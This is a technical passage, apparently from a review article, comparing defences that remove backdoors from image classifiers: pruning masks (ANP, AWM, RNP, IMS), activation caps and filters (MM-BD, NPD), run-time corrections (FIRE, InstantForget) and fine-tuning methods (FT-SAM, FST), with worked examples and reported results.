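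Clean networks also have sensitive channels, so ANP can lower their accuracy too. A stronger search can even make the repair worse. Against Blended at ε = 0.4, Wu and Wang found that increasing the search from one step to ten raised the number of pruned channels from 233 to 296 but also raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 31%. They suggest that too many channels then looked suspicious for the method to distinguish the backdoor ones.

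### How few clean images are enough?

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 channels and other units to mask, so ANP learns far fewer values than fine-tuning does. With only 50 clean images, ANP kept average attack success rates below 6%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.1 to 8.4 points, depending on the attack.

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, illustrated how ANP fails with less data, using a BadNets model. When they disturbed the weights using only ten images, the errors no longer favoured the target class, so the disturbance no longer revealed the backdoor. In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues interpret this analysis as showing that ANP becomes ineffective below 100 images, but caution that the analysis covers only CIFAR-10.

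In the detailed results, 100 looks less like a threshold. The table shows ANP's results on the BadNets model. Chai and Chen include target-class images when they calculate the success rate, so a rate near 10% means the backdoor doesn't work.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 500 | 83.4% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 11.4% |
| 50 | 81.1% | 11.2% |
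| 10 | 60.4% | 32.8% |

Against this attack, ANP fails somewhere between 50 images and ten. Against another attack, Trojan-WM, which uses a watermark as the trigger, the attack success rate after ANP was 66% with 200 images but 9% with 50. ANP does weaken as data becomes scarce, but there is no single number of images below which it fails. Any such threshold would also depend on the number of classes. A hundred images give ten examples of each class in CIFAR-10, but cover at most half of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet.

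### Disturbing the input instead

Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), the method that Chai and Chen propose, makes two changes. It disturbs the images rather than the weights, and it gives every individual weight its own multiplier rather than masking whole channels. The mask stays *soft*, meaning that multipliers can keep values between 0 and 1, so the defender does not have to choose a threshold. The objective is

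minimise over m: α · loss(x; m·w) + β · max over Δ of loss(x + Δ; m·w) + γ · (sum of the multipliers)

where x is a clean image and Δ is one change added to all the images. The sum of Δ's absolute values must not exceed a limit τ. In each round, AWM resets Δ to zero, takes several steps to make it as harmful as possible and shrinks it if it exceeds the limit. It then takes several steps to improve the mask. The final term pushes multipliers towards 0, so that the mask suppresses suspicious weights more aggressively.

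The reasoning is that a small change that spoils the predictions on many images at once is probably the trigger or something that acts like it. Chai and Chen acknowledge that the defender does not know the target class, so the search looks only for a shared change that harms predictions. The change it finds may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor.

With one image per class, AWM reduced the success rates of five attacks to between 8.7% and 10.7%, about the same as for a clean model. With ANP, they ranged from 14% to 76%. AWM also had higher clean accuracy than ANP in all five cases, but its accuracy was still 10 to 18 points below that of the original networks.

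Chai and Chen also added the changes one at a time, which gives some idea of where the improvement came from. These are the results for BadNets with ten images:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 53.3% | 34.4% |
| Soft mask on individual weights, weights still disturbed | 73.3% | 10.2% |
| Soft mask, images disturbed | 80.4% | 10.4% |
| Full AWM, with the penalty on multipliers | 76.5% | 9.0% |

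The soft mask removed one attack's backdoor before the method began to search for a trigger, and it produced most of the reduction in attack success for the other four attacks. Disturbing the images mainly improved clean accuracy, by 6 to 14 points. The mask's results cast some doubt on the explanation that ANP fails with little data because disturbing the weights no longer reveals the backdoor. Part of the problem seems to be that ANP must switch off whole channels.

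The evidence for the penalty is less convincing. With ten images, the penalty lowered accuracy in four of the five ResNet-18 cases. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that it is not adjusted for mask size, which makes it hard to find values of α, β and γ that suit different architectures.

### Unlearning the normal task first

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, RNP, that disturbs the network more drastically. RNP first trains the network to get clean images wrong, stopping when its accuracy is close to random guessing. It then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask, with one multiplier per channel, that restores as much accuracy as possible on the same images. Finally, it takes the channels whose multipliers fall below a threshold and removes them from the original network, not the damaged one.

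The first step should damage the network's ability to classify clean images but leave the backdoor largely intact, because none of the images contains a trigger. Li and colleagues report that the damaged network then tends to assign clean images to the target class. In the second step, the mask can only turn channels down, because no multiplier can exceed 1. Turning down the channels the defender wants to find, those that push images towards the target class, should therefore help restore accuracy.

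Li and colleagues describe the second step somewhat differently. In their account, the network reuses backdoor channels to make up for lost normal features, which lowers those channels' multipliers. They illustrate this with the activations that one triggered image produces in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The method assumes that unlearning spares the backdoor and biases errors towards its target. Dunnett and colleagues object that nobody has checked this assumption across a wide range of settings.

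The evidence that the procedure needs both steps is stronger. In tests on five attacks, pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoors but left clean accuracy at 12% to 41%. Learning the mask without unlearning first left attack success rates above 90%. These tests do not show which explanation is correct.

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and 12 attacks, RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. The two methods differed most on FC, an attack designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. Its success rate was 75% after ANP and 1.8% after RNP.

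The threshold still matters a great deal. On the BadNets model, the results were as follows:

| Threshold | Channels removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.70 | 41 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 178 | 86.9% | 0% |

The mask did not separate the channels into two clear groups. If it had, a wide range of thresholds would have given the same result, but moving from 0.65 to 0.70 changed whether the backdoor survived. A defender cannot see the last column, so Li and colleagues choose the threshold by pruning until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points. This works here, but it does not directly show that the backdoor has gone.

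Both methods perform worse when the attacker has poisoned few images. With 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, ANP reduced clean accuracy to 59% and left BadNets with a 76% success rate, while RNP left accuracy at 85% and the success rate at 5%. With 250 poisoned images, both eliminated the attack, but accuracy fell to 14% under ANP and 56% under RNP. Li and colleagues suspect that a backdoor learned from fewer examples is harder to distinguish from the channels around it.

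### When one channel does two jobs

*Rethinking Pruning*, by Li and colleagues, reports channels that serve both the normal task and the backdoor. A binary mask can only keep or remove such a channel, and neither choice works well. An invented layer with four channels shows the difficulty.

Each channel adds points for an image's true class. If the trigger is present, a channel may also add points for the target class, and the attack succeeds if the target class gets more points than the true class. Without a trigger, the network correctly classifies an easy image if the true class gets at least 4 points and a hard image if the true class gets at least 5.5.

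| Channel | Points for the true class | Points for the target class, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 12 |

Removing channel D takes no points from the true class, but the attack still succeeds, with 8 points for the target class and 7 for the true class. Removing C as well stops the attack, but leaves the true class with only 5 points, so the network no longer recognises hard images. No other binary mask does better. Any mask that keeps C gives the target class at least 8 points and the true class at most 7, and any mask that removes C leaves the true class with at most 5.

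A soft mask can remove D and halve C. The true class then gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points and the target class gets 4, so the attack fails, and hard images are still classified correctly. Any multiplier for C from 0.25 up to about 0.83 would work. Real channels do not simply add up like this, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate the right range.

### Learning a mask and its inverse

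Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), described in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), directly addresses channels that the backdoor and the normal task share. It learns two versions of the pruned network together. One uses a mask that should remove the backdoor and preserve performance on the normal task. The other uses the mask's inverse, which should do the opposite and so provides a second check on whether the channels were assigned correctly.

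If the inverse simply reversed every multiplier, the two versions would have to divide the network between them. Each would need enough channels in every layer to pass a signal through, which would be impossible if the mask removed only a few. IMS therefore learns two numbers for each channel. The first, a, determines which version keeps the channel, and the second, s, determines whether they share it. The paper's formulas can be shortened to

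g = σ(k(a − 0.5))

mask = g + s(1 − g)

inverse = (1 − g) + s·g

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With k = 20, the setting in the experiments, the rise is steep, so a = 0.3 gives g = 0.02 and a = 0.7 gives g = 0.98. Adding the last two formulas shows that the mask and the inverse always sum to 1 + s. If s is 0, they are exact opposites, and if s is 1, both equal 1.

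| Role of the channel | a | s | Mask | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed only for the normal task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needed only for the backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | any value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Slightly confusingly, a channel counts as "selected" when s is near 0, which makes it eligible for pruning. In the four-channel example, IMS could assign A and B to the normal task and D to the backdoor. It could not fully share C, because the mask would then keep all of C and the attack would still win by 8 points to 7. But a = 0 and s = 0.5 would give C a multiplier of about 0.5 in the mask and 1 in the inverse. The mask would then produce the soft repair described above. The inverse would leave all 12 points for the target class but only 2 for the true class, too few for even an easy image.

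Sharing lets most of the network serve both versions, but the backdoor must still depend on channels that the mask can turn down.

### Finding a trigger with the inverse

To train the two versions, Dunnett and colleagues compare the class probabilities that they produce. If q and r are two lists of probabilities, and q·r is the sum of their products class by class, then

agreement loss = −log(q·r)

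disagreement loss = −log(1 − q·r).

For q = (0.9, 0.1) and r = (0.8, 0.2), q·r is 0.74. The agreement loss is 0.30 and the disagreement loss is 1.35, so the two outputs already mostly agree.

Mask training begins with clean images only. The masked network must match the original network's predictions, and the network with the inverted mask must produce different ones. This should identify channels that are necessary only for the normal task.

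The method then alternates between two problems. The *inner problem* finds a separate change for each clean image, an approach IMS borrows from the adversarial training method SAU. The change must alter the original network's prediction, and the inverse network must give the same new prediction. Since the inverse lacks the channels most important to the normal task, a change that affects both networks in the same way must act through the shared channels or the backdoor ones.

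The *outer problem* updates a and s so that the networks meet five conditions:

| Network | Image | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Clean | Same as the original network on the clean image |
| Masked | Changed | Same as the original network on the clean image |
| Inverse | Clean | Different from the original network on the clean image |
| Inverse | Changed | Different from the original network on the clean image |
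| Inverse | Changed | Same as the original network on the changed image |

The second condition repairs the network by requiring the masked version to ignore the change and give the earlier answer. This may explain why IMS has relatively high recovery accuracy. ANP, by contrast, never trains its mask on altered images.

A further term, weighted by λ, is meant to prevent excessive pruning. As printed, it penalises large values of s, which would make more channels eligible for pruning. The results fit the stated purpose better than they fit the printed formula, since no more than about 13% of channels were eligible in any setting, and raising λ generally preserved more accuracy but left more of the backdoor.

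Dunnett and colleagues also checked whether the inner problem finds changes that resemble the real trigger. In most cases, the share of changed images classified as the target class was above chance, and the attack success rate after repair was lower when that share was higher. This supports the reasoning behind the inverse, but it is a correlation across test cases, and a defender could not use it without knowing the target class.

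### How IMS compares with its rivals

Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning ratios, each with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. The table lists the median accuracy reduction ratio, attack success rate and recovery difference ratio, in that order, as percentages. Lower is better for all three. FT-SAM and SAU are fine-tuning methods.

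| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| AWM | 0.0 / 79.0 / 87.2 | 0.0 / 74.7 / 86.6 | 0.4 / 66.5 / 82.1 |
| RNP | 0.0 / 71.1 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 89.6 |
| **IMS** | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |
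| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 23.5 / 1.9 / 57.7 | 11.6 / 2.0 / 42.1 | 4.5 / 2.3 / 37.1 |

IMS removed backdoors far more reliably than the earlier masking methods. Its advantage over fine-tuning is that it recovers more accuracy on triggered images when data is scarce. With two images per class, that accuracy reached about 61% of the original clean accuracy (a median recovery difference ratio of 38.9%), compared with 45% for FT-SAM and 42% for SAU. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM had the better median on all three measures.

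The paper describes the extra accuracy loss relative to other pruning methods as marginal, but a 17.3% loss with two images per class is substantial. ANP, AWM and RNP show zero loss, but this is weak evidence in their favor because a method that removes almost nothing also preserves accuracy.

The figures for AWM and RNP are much worse than those in their original papers. The tests differ in several ways, including the architectures and the lower poisoning ratios. RNP's narrow range of workable thresholds could also explain some of the gap, because a threshold set slightly too low leaves both the accuracy and the backdoor intact.

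IMS is also sensitive to its settings. For a ResNet trained on traffic signs, with ten images per class, raising λ from 10 to 15 increased the success rate of the input-aware attack from 1.1% to 52.1%. Skipping the initial stage on clean images raised it to 56.1%. Neither change had much effect on the success rates of BadNets and BPP, so a defender who tuned IMS on a simple attack would not notice this sensitivity.

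IMS also performed poorly against BadNets on larger images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, BadNets still had a median success rate of 90.1% after repair with ten clean images per class and 63.0% with 100. With 100 images per class, the highest median success rate on the other three datasets was 9.5%. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that IMS scales well to larger images, but their ImageNette results support this only for the other two attacks they tested.

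IMS can also be applied to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional channels to prune. Here the mask acts on the embedding dimensions, the numbers that represent each patch. The tests covered one architecture (ViT-B/16) and one dataset of traffic signs, with a poisoning ratio of 10%. Across the three amounts of clean data, median attack success rates were 2.2% to 6.9% for BadNets and at most 0.1% for BPP, and accuracy fell by no more than 4%. Recovery was also good for both attacks, with recovery difference ratios below 10%. The input-aware attack still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time, and going from 2 to 100 clean images per class made almost no difference.

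## Can an added part block the backdoor while the weights stay fixed?

A mask multiplies a channel by the same number for every image, so turning down a shared channel also affects clean images. Additive methods leave the weights unchanged and limit or filter the signals passing between layers. They assume that a trigger makes some of those signals abnormal. Dunnett and colleagues review two of them, MM-BD and Neural Polarizer Defense (NPD). Two methods from 2026, FIRE and InstantForget, make similar corrections while the model is running.

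### Capping each channel

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) is mainly a method for detecting backdoors. It searches for the input that gives each class the largest possible lead over the others, and an unusually large lead for one class suggests a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues reason that the network overfits to the trigger because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while birds or trucks vary a great deal. Some channels therefore respond to the trigger with abnormally large activations.

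The repair puts a cap on each channel's activation. Values below the cap pass through unchanged, and higher values drop to the cap. The defender learns the caps from clean images:

minimise over the caps: average squared change in the class scores + λ · (size of the caps)

Class scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The first term keeps these scores close to the original network's, and the second lowers the caps. The caps start well above normal activations, and the method adjusts λ to keep accuracy on the clean images at or above 95%.

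Suppose a network gives an image 8 points for its true class and 1 for the target class. One channel is inactive on this image but reaches 20 when the trigger is added, and each unit of activation adds half a point to the target class. The trigger raises the target's score to 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, so the attack succeeds. Capping the channel at 4 lowers that score to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the true class wins. If the channel never exceeds 4 on clean images, the cap doesn't change the network's output on them.

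The cap is useless if the trigger spreads its effect across many channels. If twenty such channels each rise from 0 to 1, together they add the same 10 points, but none comes near the cap.

Wang and colleagues ran into a case much like this. They tested the repair on ResNet-18 networks with 20 clean CIFAR-10 images per class:

| Trigger | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
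|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% / 1.8% | 91.6% / 90.6% |
| Single-colour patch | 98.4% / 5.0% | 91.4% / 89.8% |
| Blended noise patch | 96.9% / 9.9% | 91.5% / 90.8% |
| One-pixel change | 91.3% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 88.3% |
| Chessboard pattern over the whole image | 99.9% / 99.5% | 91.1% / 90.7% |

The chessboard pattern raised internal activations only slightly above those of clean images, so the caps had almost no effect. The distillation method NAD worked better against the same backdoor, reducing its success rate to 3%, but it used 250 images per class and lowered accuracy by ten points.

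The caps can also work when the trigger is not a fixed patch, because a trigger that varies from image to image can still drive the same channels too high. In separate tests, the caps reduced the success rate of WaNet from 96% to 9% and that of the input-aware attack from 99% to 12%, while clean accuracy fell by about four points in both cases.

Wang and colleagues say that a repaired model should assign triggered images to their original class, but they report only attack success and clean accuracy, so they don't show whether capping restores the true class. It may not always do so, because they observed that a backdoor also suppresses the scores of other classes, and a cap can only lower activations. If the trigger in the example also cut the true class from 8 points to 4, and a third class had 5, the capped network would output the third class.

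### Inserting a learned filter

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds one layer near the end of the network and trains only that layer. The method, NPD, is named after optical polarisers, which let through light waves of one orientation and block the rest. The added layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. At each position in the image, the convolution replaces the channel values with weighted sums of those values. Before training, it leaves them unchanged.

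This layer can combine channels, which a mask cannot do. Suppose a clean image gives two channels the values 5 and 2, and the trigger adds 4 to both, making them 9 and 6. A mask can't subtract the 4, because it only multiplies each channel by a fixed number. But the difference between the channels is 3 with or without the trigger, so a layer that passes on only the difference removes the trigger's effect and keeps some of the normal information.

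NPD trains the filter on substitutes for triggered images:

1. For each clean image x with true class y, find the most likely class other than y. Call this runner-up class r.
2. Compute a small change δ that pushes the image towards r, using the kind of search that adversarial training also relies on.
3. Adjust the filter to lower the combined loss below, then repeat with new runners-up and new changes.

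loss = −log p(y | x) − 0.4 · log(1 − p(r | x + δ)) − 0.4 · [log p(y | x + δ) + log(1 − q)]

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to a class, and q is the highest probability of any wrong class on the changed image. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second lowers the probability of the runner-up class, and the bracket raises that of the true class. NPD therefore trains for recovery, but the paper reports no recovery accuracy.

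With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, NPD reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 94.9% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. With 50 images, success rates were 0.2% for BadNets, 9% for SSBA and 11% for LF. Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, by about six points for BadNets and Blended.

The substitutes matter more for some attacks than for others. When Zhu and colleagues trained the filter on clean images alone, the success rate of BadNets fell to 1.2%, but that of Blended was still 99.6%. Placing the filter in early layers damaged accuracy, probably because small changes there grow as they pass through the rest of the network.

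Training only one layer saved little time, possibly because the search for δ still has to run through the whole network. NPD took 55 seconds, compared with 59 for the masking method ANP. Judging by the layer sizes, the trained filter should add only around 1% to the computation for each CIFAR-10 image.

Later results are less favourable. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, ran NPD on three ResNet-18 networks per attack and found average success rates of 63% for BadNets, 46% for WaNet and 13% for Blended. The WaNet results varied so much that NPD must have worked on some networks and failed on others. The test setup may explain some of the gap, because Yu used a larger BadNets patch and a slightly different architecture, and left out eight other defences because of software errors or incomplete logs.

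### Is the runner-up the attacker's target?

NPD's substitutes resemble the backdoor most closely when the runner-up is the attacker's target class. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often this happens. If the runner-up were a random wrong class, it would match the target for one in nine CIFAR-10 images outside the target class.

They compared the runner-up with alternatives. SSBA succeeded 2.8% of the time with the runner-up, 14% with changes that pushed an image towards any wrong answer, and 0.8% when they gave the method the real target. WaNet's success rate rose from 0.8% with the runner-up to 7.5% with the real target. Knowing the target helps less if the trigger warps the image rather than adding something to it.

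*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tests this more directly by training filters against the Trojan attack with different choices of class. Training with the attacker's real target steadily removed the backdoor, while training with a consistently wrong class failed to remove it. With random classes, or with no chosen class, the attack success rate fluctuated during training. NPD probably works as well as it does because its runner-up classes vary across images and training steps, and enough of them match the attacker's target.

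The new version doesn't need to guess the target class, because if an attack succeeds, the backdoored model's own prediction is the target class. The simplest variant trains a separate filter for each class, runs the image through the original network to get a prediction, and then processes the image again using the filter for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of BadNets from 1.3% to 0.9% and raised clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.7%. These gains are small for a method that needs two passes through the network for every input.

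Zhu and colleagues also prove that their training loss limits the attack's success, but only if the trigger fits within the size limit on δ. NPD's limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ2 norm of 3, whereas a white 3×3 patch on a black corner has a norm of √27, or about 5.2, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee would therefore not cover such a patch, even though the filter blocks BadNets attacks in practice.

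### Subtracting the trigger at run time

FIRE does not train anything. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, presume that at some layer, the trigger shifts the internal values of every image in roughly the same direction. If so, the defender can subtract the shift and let the rest of the network continue:

repaired values = values − estimated shift

To test this idea, they first took 100 pairs of images, identical except that one image in each pair had the real trigger, and averaged the differences between them at five points in the network. The table shows how many triggered CIFAR-10 images a PreAct-ResNet18 assigned to their true class, depending on where they subtracted this average difference.

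| Attack | Clean accuracy | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-aware | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

These measurements of recovery are unusually direct, and they support the presumption if the defender picks the right layer. Blended adds much the same faint picture to every image, so the shift is already consistent after the first convolution. The input-aware pattern differs from image to image, and a common shift appears only near the end of the network. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, recovery at the best layer came within one point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13 points.

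A real defender has no such pairs. In the practical version, FIRE needs 100 clean images and a separate detector that flags triggered inputs as they arrive. It needs no description of the trigger or the target class, but it does need triggered examples. At each layer, it estimates the shift as the average of two differences:

- the mean of the flagged inputs minus the mean of the clean images
- the mean of the flagged inputs minus the mean of the same inputs after blurring and colour changes, which should damage the trigger more than the object in the picture.

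For each flagged input, FIRE updates these estimates and tries the layers in order from the earliest. It returns the first answer that differs from the original.

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, average recovery accuracy over seven attacks was 22% for the first flagged input and 73% for the tenth. It reached 86% for BadNets and 64% for Blended, both well below the accuracy achieved with the real pairs. More examples did not always help. On traffic signs, recovery accuracy for the input-aware attack fell from 71% on the first input to 62% on the tenth.

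False alarms are a particular problem for this rule. If the detector flags a clean image that the model classifies correctly, any change to the answer makes it wrong. When Ahlers and colleagues made 20% of the flagged stream clean, average recovery on the triggered images fell by only four points, but they did not report results for the clean images.

FIRE took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per flagged input on an A100 graphics processor, after about 0.2 seconds of preparation. Ahlers and colleagues don't report the undefended network's time, so it is unclear how much FIRE adds, and the detector takes further time. ZIP, which cleans the image with a generative model, took about 1.4 seconds or more and recovered fewer images than FIRE by the tenth input in all 21 settings. ShrinkPad, a much simpler method that shrinks and pads the image, took 3 to 5 milliseconds and beat FIRE's tenth-input result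 in two of the 21 settings.

### Replacing suspicious features

Yu first tried a related idea, which mostly failed. Using 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered images, Yu found the main direction in which the trigger moves the last layer of features (the values passed to the final classifier) and removed that direction entirely. Even with the best settings, attack success rates were 14% for BadNets, 68% for WaNet, 89% for Blended and 94% for SIG, which overlays a wave pattern.

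The trigger's direction was almost parallel to the direction the classifier uses to recognise the target class. Removing the trigger's direction lowers the target's score, but the attack fails only if that drop, plus any rise in the highest score among the other classes, exceeds the target's lead. For example, if the lead is 10, the drop is 6 and the rise is 2, the classifier still predicts the target class. The poor result for Blended is consistent with FIRE's success, because Yu edited only the last layer, where FIRE also did badly against that attack.

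InstantForget therefore replaces suspicious features instead of correcting them. It measures how far an input's features h lie from the clean mean μ, taking account of how clean features normally vary:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean features. The threshold is set at the point that 10% of clean validation images exceed. Features beyond it move towards the mean of clean images from all classes except the target:

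new features = (1 − β) · h + β · (mean of non-target images)

The main tests set β to 1 and used 2,000 clean images to estimate the means and covariance. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over four attacks fell from 99.5% to 7.1%, with WaNet the highest at 28%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

But at β = 1, every flagged input gets identical features and therefore the same answer, which is right only for images that happen to belong to that class. For a flagged stop sign, this is little better than refusing to answer. When Yu reset every clean image this way, accuracy was 9.8%, about what a ten-class model would score by always giving one answer.

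InstantForget also requires the defender to know the target class, so as to leave it out of the mean, but not what the trigger looks like. When Yu used the mean of all clean images instead, attacks still succeeded 83% of the time. Yu chose the general settings using triggered validation images, but the only images needed to set up the defence on a new model are clean ones.

The same settings worked on six of eight architectures. On the other two, VGG16-BN and EfficientNet-B0, the distance test caught only 10% and 27% of triggered inputs, and attacks succeeded 89% and 72% of the time. In models trained to withstand the reset, the test caught 97% of triggered inputs, but attacks still succeeded 99.6% of the time. All flagged inputs receive the same mean features, which are supposed to be neutral, so these models must assign those features to the target class. A defender who knows the target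 class can check for this before deployment by passing the mean features through the final classifier.

Yu gives the computation per input as a formula rather than a measured time. With 512 features, computing the distance takes roughly 512², or 262,000, multiplications, while a ResNet-18 uses hundreds of millions to process one CIFAR-10 image.

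## When does ordinary fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

In ordinary fine-tuning, the defender continues training the network on the mitigation set, with the usual loss and correct labels. Fine-Pruning does this as its second step, but here it is the only step. The method assumes only that training can move the weights far enough from the backdoored solution, wherever the backdoor sits in the network.

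As in mask learning, clean images alone provide little signal for removing a backdoor. The network already classifies them well, so the gradient that drives each update is close to zero. The network's wrong answers to images with the trigger never add to the loss.

### A valley in the clean loss

An invented network with two weights shows the problem. Weight u adds to the score of an image's true class. Weight v adds to the score of the attacker's target class. It responds fully to the trigger, but also responds to clean images at a tenth of that strength. The true class therefore leads by u − 0.1v on a clean image and by u − v on a triggered one. Training aims for a lead of 1 on clean images:

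clean loss = (u − 0.1v − 1)²

The backdoored network has u = 1.3 and v = 3. Its lead on clean images is 1, so its clean loss is zero. On triggered images the lead is 1.3 − 3 = −1.7, so the target class wins. A network with u = 1 and v = 0 also has zero clean loss, but no backdoor. Every network between these two with u = 1 + 0.1v has zero clean loss as well. The attack would fail if fine-tuning moved the network along this line until v dropped below about 1.1. But the gradient is zero everywhere on the line, so fine-tuning doesn't change the network, whatever the learning rate (the setting that scales each training step).

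Now suppose that half of the clean images respond to v at a strength of 0.05 and half at 0.15. Only u = 1 and v = 0 gives both halves a lead of 1, so the loss along the valley floor now falls towards the network without a backdoor. The slope is gentle, because the average loss at the backdoored starting point is only 0.0225. Disabling the attack takes about 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 2,000 at 0.1. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 2,500 images in batches of 256 takes about 1,000 steps.

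In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The loss of a deep network generally isn't strongly convex. The paper's upper bound on the number of fine-tuning steps needed also grows with the share of poisoned data, so heavier poisoning should take longer to undo, but experiments on real networks have found nearly the opposite.

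### Where plain fine-tuning failed

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs, using 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. The gradients were small, and no larger for channels that reacted strongly to the trigger than for the others, so training did not single out the backdoor.

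The same procedure worked well against some other attacks. The table gives attack success rates after this procedure and after FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues propose, at a poisoning ratio of 10%.

| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Trojan | 100% | 35.5% | 4.1% |
| Input-aware | 98.4% | 65.9% | 1.1% |
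| Blended | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
| SSBA | 97.1% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| LF | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Average of all ten attacks tested | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that the poisoning ratio mattered too. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 1,000 images. Plain fine-tuning removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors at poisoning ratios of 10% and 20% but mostly failed at 5% and below.

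They attribute this to the features that reach the final classifier. In their plots of networks with a Blended backdoor, the features of triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning ratio, so retraining the final classifier alone was enough to break the link between the trigger and the target class. At 1%, triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the target class, so the features themselves have to change.

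### Resetting the classifier

To test this, Min and colleagues varied which parts of the network they trained. The table gives averages over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a clean-label attack), each at poisoning ratios of 1% and 0.5%. The last row shows their proposed method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST).

| What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 89.9% |
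| Final classifier only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Whole network, after resetting the classifier to random weights | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Everything except the classifier, which is reset and then frozen | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| FST | 93.3% | 0.4% |

Resetting the classifier is not enough if it can then relearn the old classes from features that have barely moved. Freezing it at random values forces the features to change, but costs accuracy. FST lets the classifier learn while pushing it away from its old weights:

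minimise over θ and w: loss(θ, w) + α · (w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

θ stands for the weights that produce the features, w for the new classifier weights and w_old for the backdoored ones. Minimizing the loss on clean images preserves the normal task. The product w · w_old multiplies the old and new weights pair by pair and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. If w_old is (3, 4), then w = (3, 4) gives 25, w = (−4, 3) gives 0 and w = (−3, −4) gives −25. The factor α sets how much this product counts relative to the clean loss. The condition on the length of w prevents training from lowering the total indefinitely by making w longer in the direction opposite to w_old. FST enforces this condition by rescaling w to the length of w_old after every step.

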